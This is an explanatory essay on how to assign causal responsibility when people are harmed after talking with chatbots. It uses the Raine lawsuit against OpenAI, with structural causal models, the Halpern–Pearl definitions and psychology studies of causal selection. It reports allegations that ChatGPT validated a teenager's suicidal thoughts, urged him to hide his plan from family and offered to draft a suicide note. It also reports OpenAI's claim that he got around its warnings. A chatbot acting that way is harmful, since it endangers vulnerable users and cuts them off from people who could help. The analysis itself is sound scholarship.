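# Causal responsibility for harms that arise when people interact with chatbots

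## The question and the concepts it needs

When a person comes to harm after talking with a chatbot (a program that writes conversational replies), the harm usually has several possible causes: what the chatbot wrote, what the person decided, how the company designed and released the chatbot, and what relatives, friends or doctors did or didn't do. Any of these is causally responsible for the harm if it helped bring it about. Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers have long studied causal responsibility, mostly through examples of poisonings, fires and road accidents. Chatbots add a difficulty because the suspected cause is text, which can do harm only by affecting the mind of someone who reads it.

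### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of regularly using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) names as defendants three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whose identities the parents do not yet know. Their account consists of allegations, and OpenAI denies the central one.

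By that account, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, and by late autumn 2024 he was writing to it about numbness, anxiety and thoughts of suicide. The parents allege that its replies validated those thoughts and kept the conversation going, and that from January 2025 they included information about methods. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that his brother knew only the version of him that Adam let him see, whereas it had seen everything. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it out of sight. Five days before his death, it offered to draft a suicide note.

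The parents trace the replies to decisions at OpenAI. GPT-4o, the model that generated them, had memory on by default, a warm first-person manner and a tendency to flatter, and the parents allege that OpenAI chose these features to keep users engaged. ChatGPT had earlier refused outright to discuss self-harm. The parents allege that five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never quit the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They also allege that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and that investors pressed for the speed. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but the company never stopped a conversation, even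 though ChatGPT will refuse to supply the text of a copyrighted book.

*In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*, by Metz for Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI answered in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT caused the death. Its lawyers wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described asking people around him for help and getting no response. According to The Decoder, the lawyers also say that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. Radio Royal reported their arguments that he had no parental consent and used ChatGPT for a purpose its terms prohibit. The lawyers also mention a new medication that Adam said made his suicidal thinking worse, and information about suicide that he said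 he had found on a website and through another AI product.

Both sides are selecting from a very long record. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents' first filing quoted portions of the chats without their context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. A San Francisco judge has coordinated the case with a dozen others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).

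| Factor | Who names it | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that validated his thoughts, gave information or urged secrecy | The parents | Events |
| Memory, human-like manner, flattery | The parents | Features of the design |
| The end of the refusal rule, the hurried launch, pressure from investors | The parents | Earlier decisions |
| No stop to the flagged conversations | The parents | Omission |
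| Suicidal thoughts from earlier years | OpenAI | Standing condition |
| A new medication | OpenAI | Event outside ChatGPT |
| Getting around warnings, breaking the terms of use | OpenAI | The user's choices |
| Information from a website and another AI product | OpenAI | Events outside ChatGPT |
| People who did not respond to him | OpenAI | Omission |
| His final decision | Both | The user's choice |

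### A cause, the cause, and how much

Nearly everything in the table could be true at once. Someone can have had suicidal thoughts for years and still have met a reply that turned them into a plan. A family can have missed signs that a chatbot urged him to hide. Much of the quarrel comes from running three questions together:

1. Was the chatbot *a* cause of the death? An event can have many causes, so a yes here rules out nothing else in the table.
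2. Was it *the* cause? Whoever answers this has picked one cause from the many and passed over the rest, a step known as causal selection.
3. How much did it contribute? This one has an answer in degrees.

OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier condition counts against the chatbot being a cause only if the condition would have led to his death anyway. If the death needed both the condition and the chatbot's replies, both were causes, and the point is about which deserves the emphasis. OpenAI's filing addresses both whether the chatbot was a cause and where the emphasis belongs. It flatly denies that the chatbot caused the death, and as a fallback it blames Adam's misuse of the product, in a passage that Radio Royal quotes as beginning "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event".

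At one point the parents overreach in the other direction, calling the death the inevitable result of OpenAI's decision to put market dominance ahead of safety. That is hard to believe, since by their own description millions of other teenagers were using the same product. They also do not need so strong a claim, because a decision can cause a death without making it inevitable.

Talk of inevitability also blurs the difference between an actual cause and a general tendency. An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome. "Flattering chatbots tend to deepen suicidal crises" is a claim about a kind of event, and it neither implies nor follows from "these replies caused this death". A chatbot could lower the suicide rate among its users, by persuading many of them to call someone, and still cause one death. It could also raise the rate without having had anything to do with a given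 user's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general whose main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about its products' safety. That charge is largely about tendencies, whereas the Raines have to establish an actual cause.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" has several senses, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* by adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. To be causally responsible for an outcome is to have been a cause of it, though not necessarily the only or most important one. To be legally liable for an outcome is to be open to a legal sanction for it. Moral responsibility covers both being the author of what happened and being open to blame for it. They also include role-responsibility, the tasks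 and duties that come with a position such as safety engineer.

They argue that nobody is morally responsible or liable for a harm without some causal connection to it, though they note that vicarious liability, as when an employer answers for an employee, complicates this. But something can help cause a harm without being responsible or liable for it, as salt on the sensors does in their example of a fatal collision at sea between a crewed vessel and an autonomous one.

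By the same reasoning, a chatbot can be a cause without being a moral agent, because a cause does not need a mind. Porter and colleagues adopt the view, which they describe as standard, that only a moral agent can be blameworthy, and that moral agency requires something like consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act from reasons of one's own, which current AI systems lack. Some philosophers argue that certain machines do have intentions, or that moral agency need not resemble the human kind, but most of them still do not hold machines morally responsible. A chatbot is also not a legal person, so it cannot be liable as a company can, which is why the Raines are suing OpenAI and not ChatGPT.

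Mixing up these senses easily leads to two mistakes. One is to say that the machine did it and stop there, which suits the people who built it. The other is to put all the blame on the person causally nearest to the harm, who in Porter and colleagues' discussion is the human operator of an automated system. In the Raine case that person was a 16-year-old in crisis. The family's attorney, Jay Edelson, accuses OpenAI of something close to this mistake when he objects that it finds fault with everyone else, including Adam. Investigators need causes to explain how a harm came about, so Porter and colleagues sensibly reject one possible remedy, which is to stop using the word "cause". Guidance from NHS England recommends this to investigators of patient safety incidents because people hear blame in the word.

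### The but-for test

The simplest test for an actual cause is the but-for test, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. Porter and colleagues prefer a more permissive test, under which X caused Y if X was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for Y. The difference matters only when something else, either already present or ready to take effect, would have produced Y without X.

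It works only once someone has said what "without X" means. If we remove ChatGPT's replies on the last night, we have to replace them with something, such as a bare refusal, a reply urging him to wake his parents, or no chatbot at all. This alternative is the contrast, and the answer can change with it. Suppose that only the reply urging him to wake his parents would have saved him. Then the actual replies caused his death in contrast with that reply, but not in contrast with a refusal or no chatbot. The chatbot would have failed to rescue him, but left him no worse off than he would have been without it. If instead he would have lived had he never used it, the chatbot made things worse. The parents make both of these separate accusations.

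The strength of the referrals as evidence also depends on the contrast. Adam had already received more than 100, which is good evidence against the claim that one more would have saved him. They are weak evidence about what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused to go on, or had never become his confidant, because he received them mixed in with all its other replies.

The outcome also needs to be specified, including its timing. In the last exchange, as his parents quote it, ChatGPT refers to a date in August that Adam had named earlier. If the replies brought his death forward to April, they were but-for causes of his death in April, even if he would otherwise have died in August. There is no reason to assume he would have, because in nearly four months a crisis can pass or somebody can notice.

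An omission can also pass the test, with the missing act as the contrast. OpenAI's failure to intervene was a cause if intervening would have kept Adam alive. Whether it would have depends on the intervention. By the parents' own figures, the moderation software scored the last image he uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk, so a rule that ended a conversation when a single image scored high would have changed nothing that night. A rule that took account of months of flagged messages might have changed the outcome.

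If an omission is a cause whenever acting would have prevented the harm, too many omissions seem to count as causes. A neighbour who happened to knock at the right moment might also have prevented the death, yet nobody lists the neighbour's staying at home among its causes. The difference may be that OpenAI had a duty to act and the neighbour had none, but this brings a judgment about duties into a test that looked purely factual, and philosophers disagree about whether such judgments belong there.

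### A model with three variables

A structural causal model makes the "would have" in the but-for test explicit. It consists of variables and of equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Three variables are enough for a first version of the dispute:

- S is the user's state: 1 if the user is in a suicidal crisis, 0 if not.
- R is the reply: 1 if it validates the crisis, 0 if it steers the user towards help.
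- H is the harm: 1 if it occurs, 0 if it does not.

A simplified version of the parents' case then has these equations:

S = 1

R = S

H = S × R

The user is in crisis for reasons outside the model. The chatbot mirrors the user, so it writes a validating reply if and only if the user is in crisis. Harm occurs if the user is in crisis and receives a validating reply. If either is missing, the product is 0 and there is no harm. The right-hand side of each equation determines the left, but not the reverse, so changing the reply does not change the user's state.

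When the user's state S is 1, the validating reply R is 1 and the harm H is 1 × 1 = 1. To test whether the reply was a but-for cause, we replace its equation with R = 0 and leave the other two unchanged. Now H = 1 × 0 = 0, so the reply was a but-for cause. If we instead set S to 0, then R and H are both 0, so the user's state was a but-for cause as well. Removing either one removes all of the harm, so it makes no sense to divide the harm between them in percentages that add up to 100.

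OpenAI's denial changes only the last equation:

H = S

The harm occurs if the user is in crisis, whatever the reply. If R is again set to 0, H stays at 1, so the reply made no difference to the harm.

Both versions fit what happened, because in each the user was in crisis, the reply was validating and the harm occurred. A complete transcript would be good evidence about R and fair evidence about S, but the dispute is over the equation for H, which no transcript contains. Simply observing more users would not help either, because in both versions the user's state determines the reply. Every user who comes to harm has therefore received a validating reply, and no unharmed user has, even if the replies have no effect. Telling the versions apart requires comparing users in the same state who received different replies.

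The parents' figures on Adam's use have the same weakness. His parents allege that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after OpenAI had loosened its rules in February. The looser rules may have drawn him in, or he may have written more because he was getting worse.

But even H = S would not show that ChatGPT played no causal part in the death. The causal model starts with the user already in crisis, and the parents allege that months of earlier replies had deepened that crisis. To represent this, the model needs a variable for the earlier replies and an equation that makes S depend on them. The replies from the preceding winter could then be causes of the death even if the reply on the last night made no difference.

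## Testing whether a chatbot's reply was a cause

The but-for test fails when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose a user in crisis receives a validating reply from a chatbot and comes to harm. Had the chatbot refused, the user would have gone to an online forum, where people would have written much the same thing. The harm would have happened anyway, so by the but-for test the chatbot's reply did not cause it. The forum did not cause it either, because nobody there wrote to the user. The test therefore leaves the harm without a cause, even though the chatbot's reply pushed the user towards it.

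In preemption, one cause brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have brought about. Halpern (2015) works through the usual example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy, and her throw fails the but-for test. Most people still think that Suzy broke the bottle.

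### Preemption: a forum in reserve

The three-variable model of the Raine dispute needs a fourth variable, F, to represent this. F is 1 if people on the forum validate the crisis and 0 if they do not. S is still the user's state, R the reply and H the harm.

S = 1

R = S

F = 1 − R

H = S × max(R, F)

The user turns to the forum only if the chatbot does not validate the crisis. Harm occurs if the user is in crisis and gets validation from either source, so the equation uses max(R, F), the larger of the two values. In the actual case, the user was in crisis (S = 1), the chatbot validated it (R = 1), the forum did not (F = 0), and harm occurred (H = 1). If we set R to 0, F becomes 1 and H is still 1 × max(0, 1) = 1. Because the harm would have occurred without the chatbot's validation, the but-for test does not count the reply as a cause.

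The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 that handles such cases. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. Under the modified version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a model M with background conditions u, if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2:** There is a set of other variables W, whose actual values are w, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
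- **AC3:** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of variables within X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model, the square brackets contain the changes we make, and ¬ means "not". AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 is a but-for test, except that when we change X, we may hold some other variables at their actual values. AC3 requires that the cause contain no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

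We may also hold nothing fixed, which makes AC2 the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) summarizes the definition as but-for causation conditional on some true fact.

In the forum case, AC1 holds because R = 1 and H = 1. AC2 holds because, if we keep F at its actual value of 0 and set R to 0, then H = 1 × max(0, 0) = 0. AC3 holds because the reply is a single event. So the reply caused the harm.

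The same step does not show that the forum was a cause. Let A be 1 if the forum exists, so that F = A × (1 − R). If we set A to 0, the harm still occurs, because the chatbot has already validated the crisis. The forum's existence would make a difference only if we held R at 0, which AC2 does not allow because R was actually 1.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that supports holding F at 0, even though F would have become 1 in the model. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway, and if her credit had been good, it would still have rejected her for being a woman. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test,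 but her gender was clearly the cause, because nobody at the bank looked at her credit. We get that answer if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. Similarly, we hold F at 0 because nobody on the forum ever wrote to the user.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, complains that theorists have argued at length about how to ignore a backup cause but hardly at all about why we should. He argues that we are rarely sure of our causal model, which is only the simplest one that fits what we know, so we should also take seriously models with fewer causal connections. On his definition, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in one of these simpler models. If we remove the connection from the forum to the harm, the harm might or might not have happened without the chatbot's reply. This seems a good reason to ignore the backup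 in chatbot cases, since we can mostly only guess what strangers on a forum would have written and how the user would have taken it.

The significance of OpenAI's point about the website and the other AI product depends on how Adam Raine used them. If he would have turned to them only after ChatGPT refused, they were backups, like the forum, and ChatGPT's replies can still be causes. If he acted on the website's information and never used ChatGPT's, the website preempted ChatGPT as a source of information, though not as a confidant. If he had taken in information from both and either would have been enough, neither was a backup, and the case has a different structure.

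### Overdetermination: two voices urging the same thing

Suppose that a chatbot and a human acquaintance both urge a user in crisis towards a harmful act, and that either would have been enough. Let P be 1 if the acquaintance urges it. Then:

H = S × max(R, P)

Here S, R and P are all 1. If we set R to 0, H is 1 × max(0, 1) = 1, and the same happens if we set P to 0 instead. Each fails the but-for test, as in the forum case. Unlike in that case, holding a variable at its actual value does not change this result, because the acquaintance really did urge the act. Setting both R and P to 0 prevents the harm, so under the modified definition the cause is the pair, R = 1 together with P = 1, and each event alone is only part of a cause.

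The original definition gives a different answer because its version of AC2 lets us set other variables to values they did not have. If we suppose that the acquaintance kept quiet, the harm occurs if R is 1 and not if R is 0. This freedom alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, so the original definition adds a condition. Roughly, with X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under the supposed circumstances, even if we return other variables on the causal path to their actual values. The chatbot's reply and the acquaintance's urging both meet that condition, so each is a cause. The 2005 update tightened the condition but gives the same answer here.

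Many lawyers would reach that answer by the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which Richard Wright developed from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It is essentially the permissive test that Porter and colleagues prefer. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were sufficient for the outcome, but would not be sufficient without the event. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses structural equations to define it. A set is sufficient if the outcome follows whatever values the remaining variables take. The set {S = 1, R = 1} guarantees harm whatever the acquaintance does, but {S = 1} does not, so the reply is a cause. By the same argument, the acquaintance's urging is also a cause.

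It seems right to count both the chatbot's reply and the acquaintance's push as causes. Otherwise the company and the acquaintance could each blame the other, and each could deny causing the harm more easily than if theirs had been the only push. The modified definition doesn't really conflict with this, because Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in the technical sense. The extra label "part of a cause" is useful because it distinguishes cases where either push was enough from cases where both were needed.

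Two influences on a person are rarely equally strong. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, either company's pollution would have been enough alone, so the deaths are overdetermined. If it takes 80, only A's pollution would have been enough alone, and only A is a cause under the modified definition. Nobody knows how to measure the influence of a chatbot or a friend in this way. A chatbot that writes to someone for hours a day might influence them more than a friend's few remarks, or the remarks might matter more because they come from a friend.

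If every part of a cause counts as a cause, something that played no role in a harm can count as a cause of it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) shows this with a story about prisoners and guns. In a chatbot version, a chatbot gives a user information that would lead to harm only if an acquaintance also encouraged the user. The acquaintance says nothing, so the user goes to a forum, whose members supply their own encouragement and information, and harm follows. The chatbot's information played no role. But if the chatbot had given no information and the acquaintance had encouraged the user, the user would have stayed away from the forum and come to no harm. Neither change alone would have been enough. The modified definition therefore makes the unused information part of a cause.

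The plain NESS test avoids that result but has another defect. Suppose the chatbot in the first forum case does refuse, so the user goes to the forum and comes to harm. The refusal was necessary to send the user to the forum, and what people wrote there was necessary for the harm. If we chain the two steps together, as Wright does, the refusal becomes a cause of the harm. It would be absurd to hold that against the chatbot, since a validating reply would have done the same damage.

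Beckers's rival definition, Counterfactual NESS, keeps the chain and also requires that some alternative to the event would not have led to the outcome along the same chain or any part of it. Under this definition the refusal is not a cause, because its alternative, the validating reply, also leads to harm, by a shorter route through the same variables. If the chatbot actually gives the validating reply, that reply is a cause, because a refusal leads to harm only by a detour through the forum. The unused information is not a cause. The definition gives the same result as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition for the forum in reserve, and in the case of the acquaintance it makes each push a cause outright. It seems better than the modified Halpern–Pearl definition for chatbots, though the cases where the two give different results are contrived.

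### Refusal, support or no chatbot

All these calculations replaced the harmful reply with a single alternative. A real reply has many alternatives, and AC2 requires only that *some* alternative would have prevented the harm. If the modeller lets R range over every possible reply, then a reply counts as a cause whenever a sufficiently wise and well-timed message would have saved the person, and a great many harmless remarks meet that condition.

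This is one more reason to name the contrast. Take three invented users, each of whom came to harm after a validating reply:

| User | After a refusal | After a supportive reply | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Ben | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Cal | Harm | No harm | No harm |

The validating reply Ana received was a cause of her harm, whichever alternative reply we compare it with. Ben's case is a failed rescue, because a supportive reply would have saved him but a refusal would not. Cal had relied on the chatbot for months, and a sudden refusal would have hurt him as badly as the validating reply did. Compared with a refusal, the chatbot's last reply to him made no difference, but the product did. Proof that refusing would not have helped is therefore a fair answer for a developer to give Ben's family, but a poor one to give Cal's, because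 his reliance on the product made a refusal harmful.

The complaint usually determines what we should compare the chatbot's reply with. To test the Raines' charge about the dropped refusal rule, we compare ChatGPT's reply with a refusal. To test their charge that it should have sent Adam to his parents, we compare the reply with one that did so. If the objection is to releasing GPT-4o at all, we compare what happened with a world where he could not have used it. In that world he might have confided in another company's chatbot, which might have written the same things. But this is another case of preemption, and we may hold fixed the fact that the other chatbot did not write them.

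### Replies that come out differently each time

A chatbot composes its reply by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates. The same message can therefore get a validating reply on one occasion and a referral to a crisis line on the next. This randomness matters when we ask whether something earlier than the reply caused harm. If OpenAI had kept its refusal rule, ChatGPT would probably have refused, but it might still have produced a bad reply. The randomness doesn't matter when we ask whether a particular reply caused harm, because we set R to the alternative reply we want to compare.

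Each equation in an ordinary structural causal model yields a single value. To include chance, the modeller must add a hidden background variable that settles each draw, and the model then determines exactly what the chatbot would have written under the old rule. The random numbers that a chatbot's software used are something like this variable. But different instructions would have produced a different list of candidate words, and the same number would have picked out an unrelated one. The result of reusing the number therefore depends on how the software happens to order its lists, which has no bearing on whether the rule was safer.

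In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) drops the hidden variable and lets an equation return a set of possible values. In one of his examples, a patient with a fatal condition goes untreated and dies. The treatment works only sometimes. Beckers argues that the patient might or might not have recovered with treatment, and that there need be no fact about which would have happened. An outcome then depends on an event if the outcome *might* have been different without the event. On this view, because ChatGPT might have refused under the old rule, the harm depends on the change of rule, provided that a refusal would have prevented the harm.

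Beckers holds the chatbot's random draws fixed at their actual outcomes, so its reply stays the same if we change something that has no effect on what the chatbot receives. Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, uses a rival account. Suppose Alice flipped a coin and it landed heads. On Barbero's account, if Alice were to flip the coin, it might land tails. Beckers objects that this is a prediction about another flip, not a claim about the one that took place. Barbero replies that only his version preserves the predictive power of causal statements. Beckers's version fits better when a person has already come to harm, but an engineer who wants to know what the chatbot will do tomorrow needs Barbero's.

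If a company's engineers later restore the old rule, replay the conversation and get a validating reply, they learn what the chatbot wrote in that run. This doesn't tell them what it would have written on the night, because random sampling could have produced a different reply. In his 2025 paper, Beckers distinguishes intervening first and observing second, as in the replay, from observing first and intervening second, as in the question about the night. He points out that the two give the same result in deterministic models, which may be why other theorists overlooked the difference. Many replays would at least yield a probability, which is one kind of evidence for a court.

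The case needs a probability, because "the chatbot might have refused" is true whether the old rule would have produced a refusal nine times in ten or once in a thousand. Beckers's 2024 paper includes a version with probabilities, though his definition of actual causation does not yet use them. The method of Urbaniak and colleagues gives a graded score by averaging over many choices of facts to hold fixed, rather than checking whether at least one choice reveals a dependence. In a synthetic model that included preemption and overdetermination, the scores agreed with the standard verdicts on all ten checks. The method needs a fitted probabilistic model to sample from. The chatbot's half of a conversation is easy to sample, but there is no comparable model of the user.

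### Conversations that feed on themselves

In a long conversation, the user's state and the chatbot's replies affect each other. The Halpern–Pearl definitions apply only to models without such loops. Giving each variable a date removes the loop. The user's state on Monday affects Monday's reply, which affects the user's state on Tuesday, and no later variable affects an earlier one. Halpern notes that using dated variables changes nothing essential in the rock-throwing case.

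An invented example shows what we learn by assigning each variable to a time. Let S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄ be the user's distress at four successive moments, with S₁ = 1, and let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be the chatbot's replies between those moments. The chatbot mirrors the user, so it validates whenever distress is at least 1. Each validating reply raises distress by 1, and each steadying reply lowers it by 1, but never below 0. Harm occurs if S₄ is at least 2.

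| What we change | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | S₄ | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| First reply steadies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Second reply steadies | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Third reply steadies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Second and third replies steady | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

The first reply is a but-for cause of the harm, although it responded to only mild distress and would probably look the most innocent in a transcript. The second and third replies overdetermine the harm, because changing either one alone would not prevent it but changing both would. An investigator who tested only the final reply would wrongly conclude that the conversation made no difference.

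If we change the first reply but hold the second and third at their actual, validating values, distress runs 1, 0, 1, 2 and the harm still occurs. The first reply therefore contributed to the harm through the later ones, in which the chatbot mirrored the distress that the first had raised. Halpern and Pass recommend holding values fixed in this way to isolate the influence along one path. This would help separate the complaint that a given message was harmful in itself from the complaint that the chatbot's habit of mirroring turned a small error into a large one.

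The method does not scale to real transcripts. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the first procedure that provably finds every actual cause in a model under the modified definition, and in tests it was practical for up to 15 variables. With one variable for the state and one for the reply in each exchange, plus one for the harm, a model reaches that size after seven exchanges, a small fraction of the chats that the Raines say Adam had in a day. Someone would have to group the exchanges into weeks or phases, and there is no obvious value to assign to a phase that mixes validating replies with referrals to a crisis line.

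Randomness makes causation harder to test, because changing one early message might have changed every later reply. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) expresses doubt that Beckers's models can capture how events unfold action by action, and instead uses the situation calculus, a logic for sequences of actions. That seems a more natural fit for a chat log, but someone still has to specify what each message does to the reader.

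### Who chooses the variables

Lumping exchanges together illustrates a general objection, that the verdict depends on the model somebody chooses. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, largely concede the point. They write that an engineer asked for the cause of a serious traffic accident may name the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the nearby pub, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable and corresponds to a choice of variables. They conclude that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective.

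The choice of variables could decide a lawsuit. A developer's expert might replace R and F in the forum case with a single variable for the source of the validation (chatbot or forum). Harm follows from either source, so the source makes no difference and the reply is no longer a cause. We naturally think the same way about a railway switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, when the two tracks rejoin before the station. Flipping the switch does not cause the train to arrive if one variable represents the track, but it does if each track has its own variable, because we can then hold the left-hand track empty. With separate variables, the equations are identical to those of the forum case. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes from other awkward cases that there must be more to causation than structural equations.

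Still, a reason to reject the expert's model is that its only options are the chatbot and the forum, so it cannot represent a user who encountered neither. A train has to take one track or the other, but a person in crisis may not find validation anywhere.

Adding variables can also change which party counts as a cause. In the overdetermined case, the acquaintance's lawyer could introduce N, which is 1 if the acquaintance urges the act and the chatbot does not, and write H = S × max(R, N). This model predicts harm in the same circumstances as before. But N was actually 0, and if we hold it there, the harm depends on the chatbot alone and the acquaintance no longer counts as a cause. The developer's lawyer could get the opposite result by adding a variable that is 1 if the chatbot urges the act and the acquaintance does not. Halpern, who discusses a forest fire with this structure, considers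 the effect a feature because a model's variables show what its maker cares about. That defense helps little when the makers are opponents in court.

A better defence is that even if the facts don't determine which variables to use, they determine which equations are correct once the variables are chosen. Halpern and Hitchcock argue this, and say that we can in principle check the equations by intervening. N implies that the acquaintance's words had an effect only when the chatbot stayed silent. That would be true if the user had made up their mind before the acquaintance spoke, in which case the chatbot preempted the acquaintance and N belongs in the model. If the chatbot and the acquaintance were both influencing the user at once, N misdescribes what happened. Halpern and Hitchcock want a lawyer to have to justify a model in this way, and the other side to know which objections to it are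 legitimate.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, examined how much verdicts about causation can change as variables are added to a model. The troublesome examples he examined fit two different stories with different intuitive answers, and the stories could be distinguished by using a more detailed model. But he also proved that even if each new variable preserves all the relations already in the model, the verdict under the updated definition can switch between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often. The switching stops if we disregard suppositions that are less normal than what actually happened. An added variable can then turn a cause into a non-cause, but no further variable can turn it back. This approach requires ranking situations by how normal they are, and a grieving family and a software company may disagree about the ranking.

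## Why one cause is singled out from many

Ranking situations by how normal they are can also help to explain causal selection, the step from calling something "a cause" to calling it "the cause". A forest fire needs oxygen, dry leaves and a lit match, but people who ask what caused it want to hear about the match. Similarly, Adam Raine could not have written to ChatGPT without a phone or a computer, yet it would be odd to call the device the cause of his death.

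### Causes and background conditions

Hart and Honoré, the legal scholars whose work led to the NESS test, explained this by separating causes from background conditions. Background conditions are part of the normal state of things, as oxygen is in a forest. A cause departs from that state, or is a person's deliberate act. The same factor can be a condition in one case and a cause in another. If a factory keeps oxygen out of a process and some leaks in, the leak is the cause of the fire. Whether a chatbot counts as a cause can also depend on what the observer considers normal. Someone who has never used one may find it extraordinary that a program talks with a teenager about wanting to die. A heavy user may find that normal and single out the new medication as the cause instead.

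The philosopher David Lewis declined to theorize about how people single out one cause from many, which he called "invidious discrimination". Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, replies that psychologists have since found regular patterns in these choices, and that the choices often serve a purpose. But Woodward treats whether something was a cause at all as a separate question. If Suzy throws a rock that shatters a bottle, she broke it regardless of how often she throws rocks or whether she was allowed to. So evidence that a user did something unusual or forbidden may make the chatbot's reply stand out less as a cause, but it doesn't show that the reply wasn't one.

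This separation also helps explain the case of the neighbour who might have knocked on the door. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a gardener fails to water some plants and they die. The Queen did not water them either, but people name only the gardener as the cause. We can say that both omissions pass the but-for test, since the plants would have lived if either person had watered them, and that the gardener's duty explains only why people single out one of the omissions.

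Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe widened the idea of the abnormal in "Cause and Norm" (2009). On their account, an event can be abnormal because it is rare, because it breaks a moral or social rule, or because a machine or an organ is not working as it should. They suggested that people pick out abnormal causes because these are good places to intervene.

### Pens, library books and motion detectors

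Knobe and Ben Fraser had already tested the effect of rule-breaking in 2008. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and none are left when the receptionist needs to write down an important message. Both did the same thing, and the shortage depended on both, but participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

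In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version with 1,000 people and five stories, including the one about the pens and one about a library's last two copies of a new book. In each story, Sam and Brook each do something necessary for the outcome, and the researchers varied whether each of them breaks a rule. Participants rated their agreement that Sam caused the outcome from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 2.99 when Sam followed the rules and 5.50 when Sam broke them.

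Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues found in 2015 that one person's rule-breaking also makes people see somebody else as less of a cause, an effect they called causal superseding. (This differs from a superseding cause in law, which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.) *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes one of their stories, in which Suzy and Billy walk into a room together and set off a motion detector that responds only when two people are there. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there, although she had done the same thing. Rare events have a similar effect. When a player needed both heads on a coin and a total above a set number on two dice to win, participants rated the coin flip as less of a cause of the win if the dice had to beat 11 than if they had to beat 2. The effect disappeared when either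 the coin or the dice alone was enough to win.

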